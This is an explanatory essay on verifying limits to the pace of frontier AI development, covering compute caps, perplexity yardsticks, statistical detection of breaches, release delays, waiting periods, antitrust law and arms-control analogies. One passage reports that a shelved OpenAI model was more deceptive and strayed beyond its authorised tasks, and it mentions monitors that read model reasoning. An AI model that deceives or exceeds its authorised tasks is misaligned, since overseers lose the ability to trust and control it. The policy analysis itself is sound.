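| Share of research done by AI | Share of code, experiments or decisions | Evaluators with internal logs | Have people approve AI's work without reading it | The same share can produce faster progress |
| Time between releases | Days between launches | Anyone | Keep building and using models in private | Each release can be a bigger jump |

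Compute is the easiest of the first three to define. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, as Scher and Thiergart's sources estimate, a fixed limit soon stops restraining developers. After two years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. Regulators could lower the limit by two-thirds each year to match, but they would first have to know how much methods had improved, and developers keep that secret.

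The share of research done by AI is the measure closest to Amodei's concern, but it has no natural unit. If AI writes 90% of a company's code but people choose 90% of its experiments, the company could report whichever figure suited it. Requiring human approval doesn't solve this, because reviewers may have too little time to check the work. An employee who approves 200 AI-designed experiments in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

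### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. According to the German news report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026), Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a long time.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log-perplexity is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually come next, so a lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, because e^0.99 is about 2.7, and a score of 0.76 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.1.

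OpenAI measures this on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they have made a specified improvement in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

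A company can get around a limit on compute by becoming more efficient, but this wouldn't get it around a limit on perplexity, because perplexity improves when methods do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who makes this point and says that greater efficiency seems to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

The first of two serious problems is that companies' scores aren't comparable. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two equally good models have a total error of 1,200 on the same document. If one divides it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their scores are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens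 would fix this. Each company also uses its own code for the test, so a neutral evaluator would need to hold a common secret text and run the test itself.

The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own scores in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining score, about 0.904, but that Anthropic's capability index gives them 127 and 142.5. A perplexity limit would have missed that 15.5-point improvement. Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. An index of what finished models can do would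 include gains from reinforcement learning, but its scores are less precise.

### When is a measured breach a real one?

Suppose a law lets a company's benchmark index rise by 10 points a year, and an evaluator measures a rise of 12, with a 95% margin of error of 3 points either way. The true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 15. Since this range includes legal values, the evaluator can't show that the company broke the law. A company whose index rose by exactly 10 points would get a reading of 12 or more about one time in ten.

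With this margin, the evaluator can establish a breach only if the reading is above 13. A company whose true rise was 13 would avoid detection half the time. The evaluator would catch a company nine times out of ten only if its true rise reached 15, so a legal limit of 10 would work more like a limit of 15. The law could instead require companies to show that they had stayed below 10. They would then need a reading of 7 or less, and would have to aim for a rise of about 5 to be fairly sure of passing.

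Testing more often would reduce the margin of error. The margin of 3 comes from comparing one score at the start of the year with one at the end. If evaluators tested every three months and drew the best-fitting line through all five scores, the margin would shrink only to about 2.7. With monthly tests it would be about 1.9, giving a range of 10.1 to 13.9, which is barely enough to establish a breach. These figures assume steady progress and independent errors. Because companies release only a few major models a year, monthly tests would require access to unreleased ones.

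Evaluators could also wait. After two years the limit would be 20 points, and a measured rise of 24 with the same margin would clearly exceed it. But by then the company would have made illegal progress for two years.

Pooling the results of several companies is quicker. If five companies each had a measured rise of 12, their average would be 12 with a margin of about 1.3. This would show that the industry as a whole had exceeded the limit, but not that any particular company had. The regulator could lower every company's limit for the next year, although that would punish careful companies along with careless ones.

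Repetition and pooling don't help if the index is wrong, because every score would share the error. When METR measured Anthropic's acceleration, reasonable methods gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. A law could prevent arguments over method by specifying the index in advance, but companies could then train their models for that test, or neglect it while improving in other areas.

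### Delaying a release is not the same as slowing down

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

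OpenAI showed restraint when it gave up its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders could see that the model didn't come out in October, but they couldn't see whether the company had slowed its development of AI. The public record would look the same whether OpenAI spent weeks finding and fixing the cause of the deception or the team building GPT-6.2 carried on as before, perhaps with help from the shelved model.

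OpenAI has also reported slowing its own development. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier. To confirm the pause, an evaluator would need records of how the company's chips were used in September. Halting one large run would do little to slow development if the same chips were running experiments for the next one.

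The evaluator would also need OpenAI's plans from before the pause, because a delay is a slowdown only if the work would otherwise have happened sooner. The same is true of Anthropic's postponed training run. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic is using the time to improve security and alignment. The delay is genuine if a schedule from October had the run starting in November, but Anthropic gave up nothing if the chips or the data were never going to be ready before January. A company that wanted outsiders to believe its next delay could give an evaluator its training schedule in advance.

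*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes a rule that would make hidden development easier to see. No model could help build its successor until it had been available to the public for at least 90 days. Outsiders could then study every model a company was allowed to use this way, though someone would still have to check that the company wasn't secretly using a newer one. The rule would also reward quick releases, but Anthropic currently holds models back because it can't yet detect misuse well enough.

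### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Anthropic's 14-day wait is easier to verify than a limit on progress, because an evaluator wouldn't have to estimate how fast progress was. The evaluator could check access logs to see who used the new model during those two weeks. They would still have to check that Anthropic didn't delay the start of the wait by continuing some minor training, use a nearly finished version of the model before the wait began, or present capability research as the safety research that the rule allows.

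But a rule that is easy to check may not achieve much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the same reasoning would apply whenever successive AI models are close in ability. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, a law would need to impose much longer waits or also limit the use of older models.

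In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. Even if six more generations of models remained before people lost control, and no progress happened during the waits, waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its rivals do. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Better verification wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is mostly about that danger.

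### Could rivals legally agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

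A pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to postpone their next models could therefore be risky for both, and the president's approval would not change the statute. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI could work on safety without an antitrust exemption. He is right about anything a company decides alone, and companies may also jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them. But the Sherman Act makes it risky for them to solve a prisoner's dilemma by agreeing that each will slow down only if the others do.

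Verification could add to the legal problem. Companies in a price-fixing cartel also need to watch each other for cheating, so a court might be suspicious of rivals that exchanged training schedules. Sending the schedules to a government agency that kept them confidential would reduce that danger.

### Who would punish a company for breaking its promise?

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that companies can't be trusted to restrain themselves, and that monitoring without penalties is weak. Karpf rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, who have government penalties behind them, and likens METR to Enron's auditor instead. Karpf would make AI companies liable when their products hack websites, and enforce this strictly enough that the companies slow down to avoid ruin.

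Karpf also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which went ahead even though the company's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI did postpone its share sale, and Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the postponement didn't remove the pressure to grow.

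Restraint may not always hurt a company's share price. Anthropic's rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei's second essay, according to Parekh. Investors may have welcomed the prospect of rules that also bound Anthropic's rivals, or they may have doubted that the company would slow down much. Being listed gives Anthropic a new reason to be truthful, because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them about something important.

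Amodei's second essay partly answers Karpf's objection. It proposes testers with the power to block training, and says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei also argues, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that liability isn't enough by itself. He is right about liability, because it applies only after the damage is done.

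Karpf's criticism still applies to current arrangements. If Anthropic used a new model on the third day of its 14-day wait, it would owe no fine under the Accord or its own promise. Monitoring alone could be enough if the race is a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma would require penalties too.

### Rivals outside the agreement

None of the six companies that signed the Accord is Chinese. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. By Raschka's measure, the best open model, which is Chinese, was only 93 days behind in December. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a 93-day lead. Amodei proposes to keep limiting China's access to chips while American companies use some of the time this gains to work on safety. That works only if the limits hold, and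 Huang has told senators that he believes smugglers are taking Nvidia's chips into China.

China's government set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, issued in October 2023. The initiative says AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with pacing. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and a plan that combines coordination among democracies with export controls looks much like a plan for such a group. The initiative proposes no limit on the speed of development. The White House did something more practical in September 2026, when it hosted a Chinese state visit and took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent some misunderstandings, but it wouldn't show either government how fast the other was developing AI.

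ABC News reports that Amodei considers a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible international agreement. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

### Are missile limits a good precedent?

Amodei argues for a speed limit by comparing it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side able to deter the other. He says that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. The treaties show that hostile states can accept limits without trusting each other or disarming.

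Missile numbers were much easier to check, though. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based long-range missile launchers at about 1,054 and 1,618. Each could count the other's silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. A satellite can find a large computing site, but it can't measure how quickly the models inside are improving.

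The 1972 agreement also had a loophole, as a compute limit does. It limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. A state with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could triple its warheads without adding a launcher, just as a developer could get three times as much from the same compute by finding better methods. Later treaties also limited warheads and let inspectors check them.

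The comparison is weakest on the consequences of cheating. A state that hid 50 extra missiles would gain little if its rival still had 1,000 with which to retaliate. But if one state kept to 10 points a year on a capability index while the other secretly gained 15, the cheater would be 10 points ahead after two years, a full year's progress at the permitted rate. If its better models also sped up its research, the lead would grow even faster. Rivals would therefore want to catch a breach of a speed limit sooner than a few hidden missiles, even though the breach is harder to detect.
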